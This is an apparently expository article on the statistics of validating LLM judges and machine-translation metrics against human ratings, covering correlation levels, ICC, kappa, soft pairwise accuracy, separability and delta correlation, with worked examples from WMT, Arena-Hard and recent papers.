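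$$\text{MAD}=1.483\times\operatorname{median}\left(|s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)|\right)\qquad z_i=\frac{s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

and remove any system with $z_i$ above 2.5 or below −2.5. (The factor 1.483 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when scores are normally distributed.) They avoid the ordinary mean and standard deviation because outliers distort both. With eight models, in fact, no score can ever be more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

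### The four best systems

The organisers of the 2019 competition had already noticed that correlations fell when they dropped the weakest systems one by one. In 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlations fell towards zero or became negative once only the best four systems remained. For English–German, BLEU's correlation was 0.97 with all 22 systems, below 0.5 with the best ten and negative with the best four. The organisers concluded that BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

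Mathur and colleagues replied that four systems are too few to support this. They moved a window of constant size from the worst systems to the best, instead of shrinking the set. With four systems in the window, the coefficients fluctuated at every level of quality. In the German–English data, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its coefficient was −1 for those ranked first to fourth, even though the two groups share three systems.

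Such jumps are unsurprising, since with four systems the Fisher interval around a coefficient of zero runs from −0.96 to 0.96. Mathur and colleagues also found that agreement didn't fall consistently as quality rose. In the English–Chinese data, agreement increased among the top systems, even though the best of them were close to human quality.

However, their reply shows only that coefficients from four systems can't settle whether metrics work well on the best systems. The best systems are often close in quality, so range restriction would lower the correlation even if BLEU's errors were no larger for them than for other systems. Whatever the cause, a low correlation still means that BLEU is an unreliable guide for choosing between two of those systems.

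### Selecting the models and reporting the result

1. Decide which models users will compare with the evaluation, for example those that a company might realistically buy this year. Compute the standard deviation of their reference scores.
2. Choose the validation models before running the new evaluation on them. Include as many as possible from the group in step 1, and add weaker models only if the evaluation will also have to rank those. Twenty independent models are a reasonable minimum. To show that agreement is above 0.8, even an observed $r$ of 0.90 needs at least 31.
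3. Cover different developers and training methods, with one or two models from each family. Wei also suggests adding deliberate variations of one system, such as copies trained on less data, which test whether the evaluation detects the small changes that developers make. Treat these as a separate test, because they are far from independent.
4. Plot the new scores against the reference scores and label the families. Find outliers from the reference scores alone.
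5. Report the coefficient three times: for all models, without outliers, and for the group in step 1. Give the number of models, the standard deviation of their reference scores and a confidence interval each time, and say whether the interval comes from resampling models, questions or both.
6. Before claiming better agreement than a rival evaluation, run both on the same models and report an interval or a test for the difference.

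If only six models are left in the group from step 1, the interval will be very wide. The developer should still report it, and should not use the narrower interval from the full set to support a claim about those six.

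## Choosing the level of comparison and the statistic

After choosing the reference and the models, a developer still has to decide what to correlate. An LLM judge that grades 500 answers from each of 20 models produces 10,000 scores. The developer can compare these with human ratings one by one, or average both for each model and compare the 20 pairs of averages. The same data can give a mediocre coefficient with one method and a nearly perfect one with the other.

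### Three correlations from the same scores

Let $x_{mp}$ be the reference score for model $m$'s answer to prompt $p$, and $y_{mp}$ the new method's score for the same answer. Write $\bar x_p$ for the average over all answers to prompt $p$, and $\bar x_m$ for the average over all answers from model $m$. Then

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\operatorname{corr}(x_{mp},\,y_{mp})$$

$$r_{\text{within}}=\operatorname{corr}(x_{mp}-\bar x_p,\;y_{mp}-\bar y_p)$$

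$$r_{\text{system}}=\operatorname{corr}(\bar x_m,\,\bar y_m)$$

where corr is Pearson's formula. The pooled correlation treats every answer as one point, whichever prompt it responds to. The within-prompt correlation keeps only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Both are item-level correlations, and papers often don't say which one they report. The system-level correlation has one point per model.

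Suppose people and a judge each score two answers to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Human scores | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8 | 8, 9 |
| 2 | 6, 5 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |

The judge picks the worse answer to every prompt, and the within-prompt correlation is −1. The pooled correlation is still $34.5/37.5 = 0.92$, which most papers would present as a success. The judge and the people agree only that prompt 1 got good answers and prompt 3 got bad ones.

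Splitting each score into its prompt's average and a deviation from that average shows where the 0.92 comes from. If $b_x$ and $b_y$ are the shares of the variance that lie between prompts, then

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{b_xb_y}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-b_x)(1-b_y)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompts' averages. In the example, 96% of the variance lies between prompts for both raters, so the pooled figure is $0.96\times1+0.04\times(-1)=0.92$. A developer could raise it further by adding some very easy and very hard prompts.

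### Matching the level to the use

To rank models, a developer needs the system-level correlation, because the ranking depends only on each model's average score. Errors on individual answers don't affect the ranking if they cancel out in the average.

Filtering requires a judge to compare answers to different prompts. For example, a company might let a chatbot send only the answers that a judge scores at 7 or above. The pooled correlation is relevant here, and its sensitivity to prompt difficulty is appropriate because a bad answer to a hard prompt should also fail. But the judge's scores must also be at the right level, which a correlation doesn't measure. A more direct test is to measure the share of bad answers that pass the chosen threshold and the share of good answers that fail it.

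Many systems generate several answers to a prompt and show the user the one that a judge scores highest, a method called best-of-$n$ selection. This method depends entirely on the within-prompt differences. Training a model on a judge's preferences between answers to the same prompt also depends on them.

### Why averages agree better than single scores

System-level coefficients are usually the highest of the three, largely because averaging removes noise. Suppose that, once the prompt averages are gone, each score is the model's true quality plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and equally large for both methods. If $V_T$ is the variance of true quality and $V_E$ the variance of the errors, the within-prompt correlation is

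$$r=\frac{V_T}{V_T+V_E}$$

Averaging over $k$ prompts leaves $V_T$ unchanged and divides the error variance by $k$, so

$$r_{\text{system}}=\frac{V_T}{V_T+V_E/k}=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula, which for $k=2$ corrects split-half reliability.

| Within-prompt correlation | 10 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
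| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A judge that is barely better than chance at comparing two answers can therefore rank models almost perfectly, given enough prompts. This helps benchmarks, but a system-level correlation of 0.98 is very weak evidence of how well the judge handles single answers. System-level coefficients also aren't directly comparable between tests with different numbers of prompts.

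Averaging over prompts doesn't remove errors that recur on every prompt. If model A had written the first answer in each pair of the small example and model B the second, people would give A an average of 6 and B an average of 5, but the judge would give A 5 and B 6. More prompts of the same kind would only make the judge's wrong ranking look more certain.

### Choosing the best of four answers

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the gap between pooled and within-prompt agreement on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg used the scores that came with the data as the reference, without checking them further.

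The main outcome was *recovery*, the share of the possible gain that the judge's choices captured:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of judge's picks}-\text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best answers}-\text{quality of random picks}}$$

Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74. A judge that always chose the second-best answer would get 0.70, so its recovery would be negative even though it would rank most pairs correctly. Recovery therefore depends heavily on whether the judge can spot the best answer.

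The pooled correlation in the study was 0.47, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Splitting the pooled correlation of 0.47 with the formula gives about 0.41 from agreement about the prompts and only 0.06 from agreement about the answers.

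The judge also used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparisons. When the scores differed, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. Agreement falls to 55.2% if each tie counts as half right, which is what a coin flip would average.

This test was hard because three of the four answers came from the same Llama model and probably differed little in quality. It was also realistic, since best-of-$n$ systems usually draw all their candidates from a single model.

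When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare the two answers in each of 7,000 pairs directly instead of scoring them separately, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. For pairs that had tied on separate scores although the reference preferred one answer, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could evidently distinguish many answers it had scored equally.

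The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to reject. Landesberg also found that the gains did not always carry over to stricter tests with four answers. Comparing four answers in pairs takes six calls to the judge instead of four, or twelve if each pair appears in both orders.

### Judges that agree about models but less about answers

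*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) compared LLM judges with one another instead of with people. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each graded answers by 32 models to 100 writing tasks at 11 temperature settings, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. Pairs of judges ranked the models almost identically, with an average Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.99, but agreed less on single answers, where the average Pearson's $r$ was 0.72.

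The models ranged from raw pretrained models to reasoning models, with average scores between 1.2 and 7.8 out of 10. Such a wide range makes a $\rho$ of 0.99 much easier to reach, and averaging over 100 tasks makes it easier still.

Song and colleagues calculated the 0.72 correlation separately for each model, across its answers to different tasks. It is therefore neither pooled nor within-prompt, and it partly reflects agreement about which tasks the model did badly on. Song and colleagues treat it as a warning for people who train models on judges' scores, but such training depends on comparing answers to the same task. Going by Landesberg's data, agreement on those comparisons could well be lower.

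Song and colleagues also found that judges agreed less about better models. The average $r$ was 0.81 for raw pretrained models and 0.76 for reasoning models. They suggest that judges rely on surface features such as formatting and fluency, which are enough to spot a bad answer but not to grade a good one. Range restriction is a simpler explanation, since a strong model's answers may all be of similar quality. The raw version of Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest scores, averaging 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, and agreement about it was only 0.60, among the lowest in the study. That fits range restriction better than the idea that bad answers are easy to agree on.

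An individual example gives stronger evidence for shared surface features. Claude and Gemini gave 9.3 and 9.9 to a pitch for a tutoring company in China, although a 2021 policy had banned that type of business. When the judges first had to write down what they knew about the subject and set their own criteria, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

The procedure lowered agreement between judges for both models that Song and colleagues tested this way, for instance from 0.64 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1. They interpret the drop as evidence that the earlier consensus was shallow, but judges who write their own criteria may instead be grading different things. Much of the lost agreement came back when all the judges used the same names for the scoring dimensions. A high correlation between two judges can therefore partly reflect a shared rubric.

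### Constant offsets and rating scales

Correlation is unaffected by a constant offset between the judge's scores and people's. The offset doesn't change the ranking, but it can change which answers pass a filter. If people score five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores each one two points higher, a threshold of 5 lets through one answer by the people's scores and three by the judge's.

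The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) detects the difference. There are several versions, and the one for absolute agreement suits this purpose. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat each score as an overall average plus an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and an error. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{V_{\text{items}}}{V_{\text{items}}+V_{\text{raters}}+V_{\text{error}}}$$

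In the example, the items contribute a variance of 2.5, the raters 2 and the errors 0, so the ICC is $2.5/4.5$, or 0.56. The offset lowers the ICC by adding to the variance between raters.

Other distortions affect the statistics differently. The human scores are again 1 to 5.

| Judge's scores | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pearson's $r$ | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score plus 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Half the human score | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
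| Human score squared | 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

A low ICC with a high $r$ suggests that a developer can correct the judge's scores by rescaling them. If both are low, rescaling won't help much. Song and colleagues report an average ICC of 0.67, close to their $r$ of 0.72, so differences in how generously the judges graded probably account for little of their disagreement.

Li and colleagues used the ICC to test whether the rating scale affects agreement between human and LLM scores. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They could give fractional scores on all three, so the coarser scales did not force them to round. Agreement between the average human score and the average LLM score was highest on 0–5, lower on 0–100 and lowest on 0–10, so it did not fall steadily as the scale got longer.

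Adopting the 0–5 scale everywhere would be premature, because the best scale varied by benchmark and each benchmark supplied only 25 items. Pooling six benchmarks also has the same effect as pooling prompts, because raters can agree that one benchmark's items deserve higher scores than another's without agreeing on how to score the items within either. Li and colleagues warn that pooled reliability hid large differences between benchmarks.

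An LLM's scores on different scales were fairly consistent for tasks such as rating the similarity of two sentences, but much less consistent for rating the quality of summaries and open-ended answers. A developer who validates a judge on one scale therefore can't assume that the result holds on another.

### Cohen's κ and the missing ties

Many judges give a verdict instead of a score: A is better, B is better, or they tie. The simplest statistic is the percentage of verdicts that match people's, but some matches happen by chance. Cohen's $\kappa$ adjusts for this:

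$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_c h_c\,j_c$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $h_c$ and $j_c$ are the shares of items to which people and the judge give label $c$. If both choose A for half the items and B for the rest, $p_e$ is 0.5, so agreement of 85% gives $\kappa=0.35/0.5=0.70$. If 85% of the human labels were A, a judge that always chose A would also reach 85% agreement, but its $\kappa$ would be zero.

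In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three sets of paired answers, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, for which experts had compared 2,391 pairs of answers, the best judges agreed with people about 85% of the time, but $\kappa$ was only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third on labels divided evenly between A, B and tie.

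With $p_e=1/3$, agreement of 85% gives a $\kappa$ of 0.775, not 0.48. Even two balanced labels would give 0.70. Norman and colleagues also say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but chance agreement is higher when the same label dominates for both raters.

A better explanation is that the two figures cover different pairs. The 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, while the $\kappa$ seems to include them, since a chance level of one third implies three labels. Two rough calculations show whether this is enough to explain the gap.

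Suppose people call a share $t$ of the pairs ties, split the rest evenly, and the judge never calls a tie. The judge is then wrong on every human tie, so $p_o=0.85(1-t)$ and $p_e=0.5(1-t)$, which gives

$$\kappa=0.70\times\frac{1-t}{1+t}$$

This equals 0.48 if people call 19% of the pairs ties. If the human labels really are divided into thirds, however, a $\kappa$ of 0.48 requires agreement on about 65% of all pairs. The pairs without ties supply 57 of those percentage points, so the judge would have to recognise about a quarter of the human ties. Both scenarios are plausible, and the missing ties can explain the rest of the gap.

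RewardBench, another of the three sets, provides a check because it has no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement there was 95.6%, which implies a $\kappa$ of 0.91 if the two labels are balanced, and the reported value is 0.90. On MT-Bench, the same calculation gives 0.70 from its 84.9% agreement, but the reported value is 0.51.

So of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, chance accounts for about 15 and the ties probably for the other 22. The lower figure is correct, and useful to anyone who wants the judge to recognise ties, but it doesn't show that 85% agreement on clear preferences is mostly luck. The advice to report $\kappa$ next to raw agreement is sound, provided both cover the same pairs.

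### Judges that change places

In the same data, a judge's rank could change greatly from one test to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs have objectively correct labels in subjects such as mathematics and coding. MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench.

Some of this is noise, because all 21 judges had a $\kappa$ between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, and neighbouring judges differed by less than 0.01 on average. On JudgeBench, $\kappa$ ranged more widely, from 0.27 to 0.88.

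But noise doesn't fully explain why the benchmarks rank judges differently. From the published ranks, Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.50 between MT-Bench and either of them. MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred, so it may reward a skill other than telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer choosing a judge should test it on the kind of labels it will have to reproduce.

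A judge's agreement with itself can't replace these checks, because a judge that always chose the answer on the left would be perfectly reliable. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but when Norman and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected without position bias.

### How WMT changed its statistic

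WMT has compared translation metrics with human ratings since 2008, and its organisers have replaced their main system-level statistic several times. They began with Spearman's $\rho$, which uses only ranks, so it penalises a metric equally for swapping two neighbouring systems whether their human scores are nearly equal or far apart. They later moved to Pearson's $r$, which accounts for the size of the gaps, but a few very weak systems can largely determine its value, as the 2019 results showed.

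From 2021 to 2023, the WMT Metrics Shared Task used pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as human judgement. This is equivalent to Kendall's $\tau$ when there are no ties. The task also used Pearson's $r$ until 2024. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* that they dropped Pearson's $r$ because people mostly use metrics to rank systems or translations, and much less often to estimate an absolute score.

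Pairwise accuracy has a weakness of its own. If two systems are practically equal, the human order is close to a coin flip, and a metric gains or loses a full point for matching it. The statistic that WMT adopted in 2024, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), replaces the yes-or-no question with a comparison of certainty:

$$\text{SPA}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^{\text{human}}_{ij}-p^{\text{metric}}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

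For each pair of systems, $p_{ij}$ is the p-value of a test of whether system $i$ is better than system $j$. It is near 0 if $i$ is clearly better, near 0.5 if the two are about equal and near 1 if $j$ is clearly better. (The test has to be one-sided. With a two-sided test, a metric that was confidently wrong would get full marks.)

| Human p-value | Metric's p-value | Pairwise accuracy | Soft score |
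|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |

In the third row, the human judgements and the metric both show the systems as almost equal, so the metric gets most of the credit even though it reverses their order. In the fourth, the metric gets the order right but greatly overstates how certain it is.

To evaluate metrics on single translations, Freitag and colleagues compare only translations of the same source text, as in a within-prompt correlation. A metric gets a point for each pair where its ranking matches the human ranking, including ties. Since most metrics almost never give two translations the same score, the organisers choose a threshold for each metric and treat smaller differences as ties.

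This accuracy doesn't correct for chance, which made the 2024 English–Spanish results almost meaningless. The organisers include a control that uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a text the same score and ties every pair. It reached 0.680 for English–Spanish, presumably because people had tied about 68% of the pairs, and the best metric reached only 0.689. For English–German, the control scored 0.429 and the best metric 0.542.

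### The 2025 and 2026 results

In 2025, the competition covered 16 language pairs, and the organisers also ran general-purpose LLMs as judges. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over the 14 pairs that had human reference translations.

| Method | Ranking systems (SPA) | Comparing translations of one text (accuracy) |
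|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, based on OpenAI's o3 | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Control, source text only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was the best method for ranking systems, but it was worse at comparing translations of the same text than both BLEU and chrF, a 2015 metric that counts shared sequences of characters.

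Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and called for further analysis. They note that the source texts were longer and harder than in earlier years, and that translation quality varied more. Ties may partly explain the result. Judging from the control's score, people tied only about 19% of pairs, whereas LLM judges tend to give a few round scores, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's study, and no threshold can separate two translations with the same score. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.176, about what a method that tied every pair would get.

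Changing from pairwise accuracy to SPA changed the scores by only 0.03 at most, but it made the comparison between metrics more precise. Significance tests divided the metrics into 20 groups with SPA and 10 with pairwise accuracy.

Lavie and colleagues separately tested how well each method would work as a filter, which neither column of the table shows. Each method had to flag disastrous translations, defined as those that people scored below 10 out of 100. Many of these were in the wrong dialect or script. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged translations that were disastrous with the share of disastrous translations that were flagged. For English–Bhojpuri, a second human annotator reached 78%, while GPT-4.1 reached only 39%, even with the best possible threshold. COMETKiwi, which was among the worst methods at ranking systems, reached 58%.

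For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) kept both levels but changed how it collected human ratings. Annotators saw three systems' translations of the same text side by side, which should make their ratings more useful for comparisons within a text. The findings paper, which the organisers presented in October, is subtitled *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, according to the conference programme on Machine Translate.

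Other competitions have adopted the same division. IWSLT's 2026 Speech Translation Metrics track uses $\tau_b$ within each source text to test whether a metric can choose the best translation, and SPA to test whether it can rank systems.

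## Testing whether the evaluation can tell similar models apart

In April 2024, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard ranked the same 20 models almost equally well, with Spearman's ρ of 0.90 and 0.93 against Chatbot Arena. But MT-Bench's scores were much less precise. Only 43 of the 190 pairs of models had confidence intervals that didn't overlap, compared with 166 on Arena-Hard. A developer checking whether this week's version of a model was better than last week's would have learned much less from MT-Bench, a difference barely reflected in ρ.

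*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the comparison, introduced Arena-Hard and three statistics meant to show what ρ does not measure.

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.642 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
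| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Pair-rank Brier score (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

### Separability

*Separability* is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Li and colleagues bootstrapped the intervals by recomputing every model's score on each of 100 random resamples of the judge's verdicts.

Arena-Hard's figure is high partly because it has 500 prompts, while MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions. The choice of prompts also matters. Li and colleagues started from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, had an LLM check each one for seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and kept only those with at least six of them. A judge then compared every model's answers with those of the same baseline model, an early version of GPT-4.

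Requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict test. If two scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors, whereas an ordinary test of the difference requires a gap of 2.77. On the Arena-Hard leaderboard, GPT-4o mini scored 74.9 (interval 72.4 to 76.8) and Mistral Large 2 scored 70.4 (68.8 to 72.5). The intervals overlap by a tenth of a point, so the pair counts as inseparable, but a direct test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.002. Separability is therefore more useful for comparing whole benchmarks than for comparing two models, where it is better to test the difference itself.

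Separating models also doesn't show that the evaluation ranks them in the right order. A benchmark that scored answers by length would separate nearly every pair of models if it had enough prompts. The experiments with Arena-Hard include several variants that separate models with high confidence but often put them in the wrong order.

| Evaluation | Separability | ρ with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
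| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 87.4% | 0.932 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude 3 Opus as judge | 83.7% | 0.770 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3 70B as judge | 81.6% | 0.705 |
| 250 selected prompts from WildChat | 86.7% | 0.915 |
| 250 random prompts from WildChat | 75.6% | 0.455 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 0.899 |

The random prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, separated more than three times as many pairs of models as MT-Bench but produced a far worse ranking. An evaluation can have good separability without good correlation, or the reverse, so a developer needs both.

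### Agreement with confidence, and the 98.6% figure

*Agreement with confidence* combines the two. Each pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the reference both separate the models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The metric is the average score over all pairs.

By that definition, agreement can't exceed separability, because every pair that the benchmark can't separate contributes 0. Yet the reported agreement is higher than separability for both Arena-Hard (90.9% against 87.4%) and MT-Bench (26.6% against 22.6%). The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues divided by the number of pairs that Chatbot Arena separates instead of by all 190. In another of their comparisons, the four agreement figures are 98.6%, 94.4%, 83.8% and 30.3% (MT-Bench), which match 140, 134, 119 and 43 pairs out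 of 142. If this reading is right, MT-Bench put all 43 pairs that it separated in the same order as the users' votes did, and its agreement was low only because it separated so few.

The 98.6% in that comparison is Arena-Hard's best-known figure. The abstract reports "98.6% correlation with human preference rankings", but the reference was a narrower ranking, based only on English votes on hard prompts, with style control applied to both the votes and the judge. Under those conditions, ρ and agreement with confidence both happened to be 98.6%. Against the ordinary English ranking, ρ was 93.2%. The narrower comparison is a fair test of a benchmark made of hard prompts, but anyone who uses Arena-Hard to predict a model's place in the ordinary English ranking should expect the lower figure. Under the published definition of agreement, 140 pairs out of 190 is only 74%.

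### The pair-rank Brier score

Separability divides pairs into two groups, so a pair whose intervals barely overlap counts the same as a pair with identical scores. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, keeps the degree of confidence. For each pair, let $p_{ij}$ be the share of resamples in which model $i$ scores below model $j$, and let $o_{ij}$ be 1 if the reference also places $i$ below $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ pairs,

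$$B=\frac1N\sum_{i<j}(p_{ij}-o_{ij})^2$$

A benchmark that gives the right order a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.01 for that pair, and one that gives it 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.16. If they give those probabilities to the wrong order instead, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.36, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. A benchmark that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

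MT-Bench has a better Brier score than AlpacaEval (0.09 against 0.11), although it separates about a quarter as many pairs and has a lower ρ. Its scores are imprecise, but when they rank two models in the wrong order, the estimated probability of that order tends to be near 0.5.

This version's weakness is that it treats the reference's order as certain. Chatbot Arena could separate only 163 of the 190 pairs. For the other 27, a benchmark that rightly gives a probability near 0.5 is still penalized about 0.25 per pair. Soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted in the same year, avoids this penalty by comparing the benchmark's certainty with the reference's.

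### Delta correlation

All three statistics are computed over all pairs, including the easy ones. Another approach is to discard the easy pairs and see how the evaluation does on the rest.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) surveyed recent summarisation papers and found that a new system typically beat the previous best by about 0.5 ROUGE points, whereas validation studies included systems 5 or 10 points apart. It therefore proposed *delta correlation*, as the method is now known, which computes Kendall's τ only on pairs of systems whose metric scores differ by between $\ell$ and $u$ points. The limits apply to the metric's scores rather than the human ratings because researchers use the metric's scores to decide whether an improvement is real.

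Over all pairs, the τ between ROUGE-1 and human ratings was 0.45 on one set of summaries and 0.73 on another. Restricting the pairs with $\ell=0$ and $u=0.5$ lowered it to 0.08 and 0.0. On the first set, the τ for BERTScore, the metric based on numerical vectors, fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest 20%.

These values are rough. The first set had 16 systems and 120 pairs, about 24 of them within 0.5 points. Without ties, a τ of 0.08 would mean ROUGE ordered 13 of those pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly. Deutsch and colleagues also warn that the human ratings may be too noisy to show which of two similar systems is better. People had rated only 100 summaries per system, and when they drew two random samples of that size, the τ between the two resulting human rankings was only 0.8 to 0.85, even with the easy pairs included.

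Validation studies could at least remove most of the noise on the metric's side. They usually compute a metric only on the summaries that people have rated, but running an automatic metric on the rest costs almost nothing. Scoring summaries of all 11,490 test articles instead of 100 narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by 51% on one set and 16% on the other. The same method works for any benchmark where people have rated only a sample of the outputs, though it is more expensive with an LLM judge.

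Despite the near-zero figures, they conclude that progress on ROUGE goes in the right direction on average, even though many individual steps go the wrong way. They compare it to stochastic gradient descent, the noisy procedure used to train neural networks.

### The same test on LLM judges

*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) applied delta correlation to the benchmarks that developers were using to compare chat models, with Chatbot Arena as the reference. The margins were chosen to match the improvements that recent papers reported, about 2 points on most benchmarks and 0.5 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

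| Evaluation | τ, all pairs | τ, gaps typical of recent papers | τ, gaps under 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.34 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 | – |

Assuming there were no ties, length-controlled AlpacaEval ordered 93% of all model pairs as users did, but only 60% of the pairs less than 2 points apart. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on training models from preferences evaluated their results with AlpacaEval alone. A 1.5-point improvement in one of those papers is weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

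The values for even smaller gaps are erratic. MixEval-Hard's τ is −1.0 for gaps under 0.3 points, −0.60 under 0.5 and −0.25 under 1. These values presumably come from a handful of pairs, since a good benchmark is unlikely to put every closely matched pair in the wrong order.

### Comparing every model with one opponent

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model's answers with those of one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues suspected that this made similar models harder to tell apart. If the opponent is far stronger than two weak models, it beats both on nearly every prompt, so both score close to zero.

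The Bradley–Terry model shows how much information this loses. If a model wins a share $p$ of its comparisons, a small gain in strength raises its win rate in proportion to $p(1-p)$, while the standard error of the win rate is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the number of prompts needed to detect a given difference in strength is proportional to

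$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The number of prompts needed is smallest at a win rate of $p=0.5$. It is 2.8 times as large for a model that wins 10% of the time, and almost 13 times as large for one that wins 2%.

To test the idea on human judgements, Xu and colleagues took about 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. For each of the ten most common models, they kept only the votes that involved it and ranked the others by how often they beat it. These rankings had a τ of only 0.40 to 0.58 with the official one. The ranking based on GPT-4 Turbo's November 2023 preview, AlpacaEval's default opponent, agreed least with the official one.

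Part of this disagreement comes from a shortage of votes. The ten models averaged about 4,900 votes each, or roughly 78 per opponent, and a win rate based on 78 votes has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. The official ranking uses every vote. A fairer comparison would have fitted the Bradley–Terry model to a random sample of about 4,900 votes, to separate the effect of the fixed opponent from the effect of having less data. But noise can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 Turbo had the most votes of the ten and the lowest τ.

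The tier analysis supports the explanation based on strength. Xu and colleagues divided the models into four tiers by official score and measured how far each single-opponent ranking moved the models in each tier. Opponents generally ranked models near their own level most accurately. GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate than the other opponents on the lower tiers and more accurate than all of them on the top tier.

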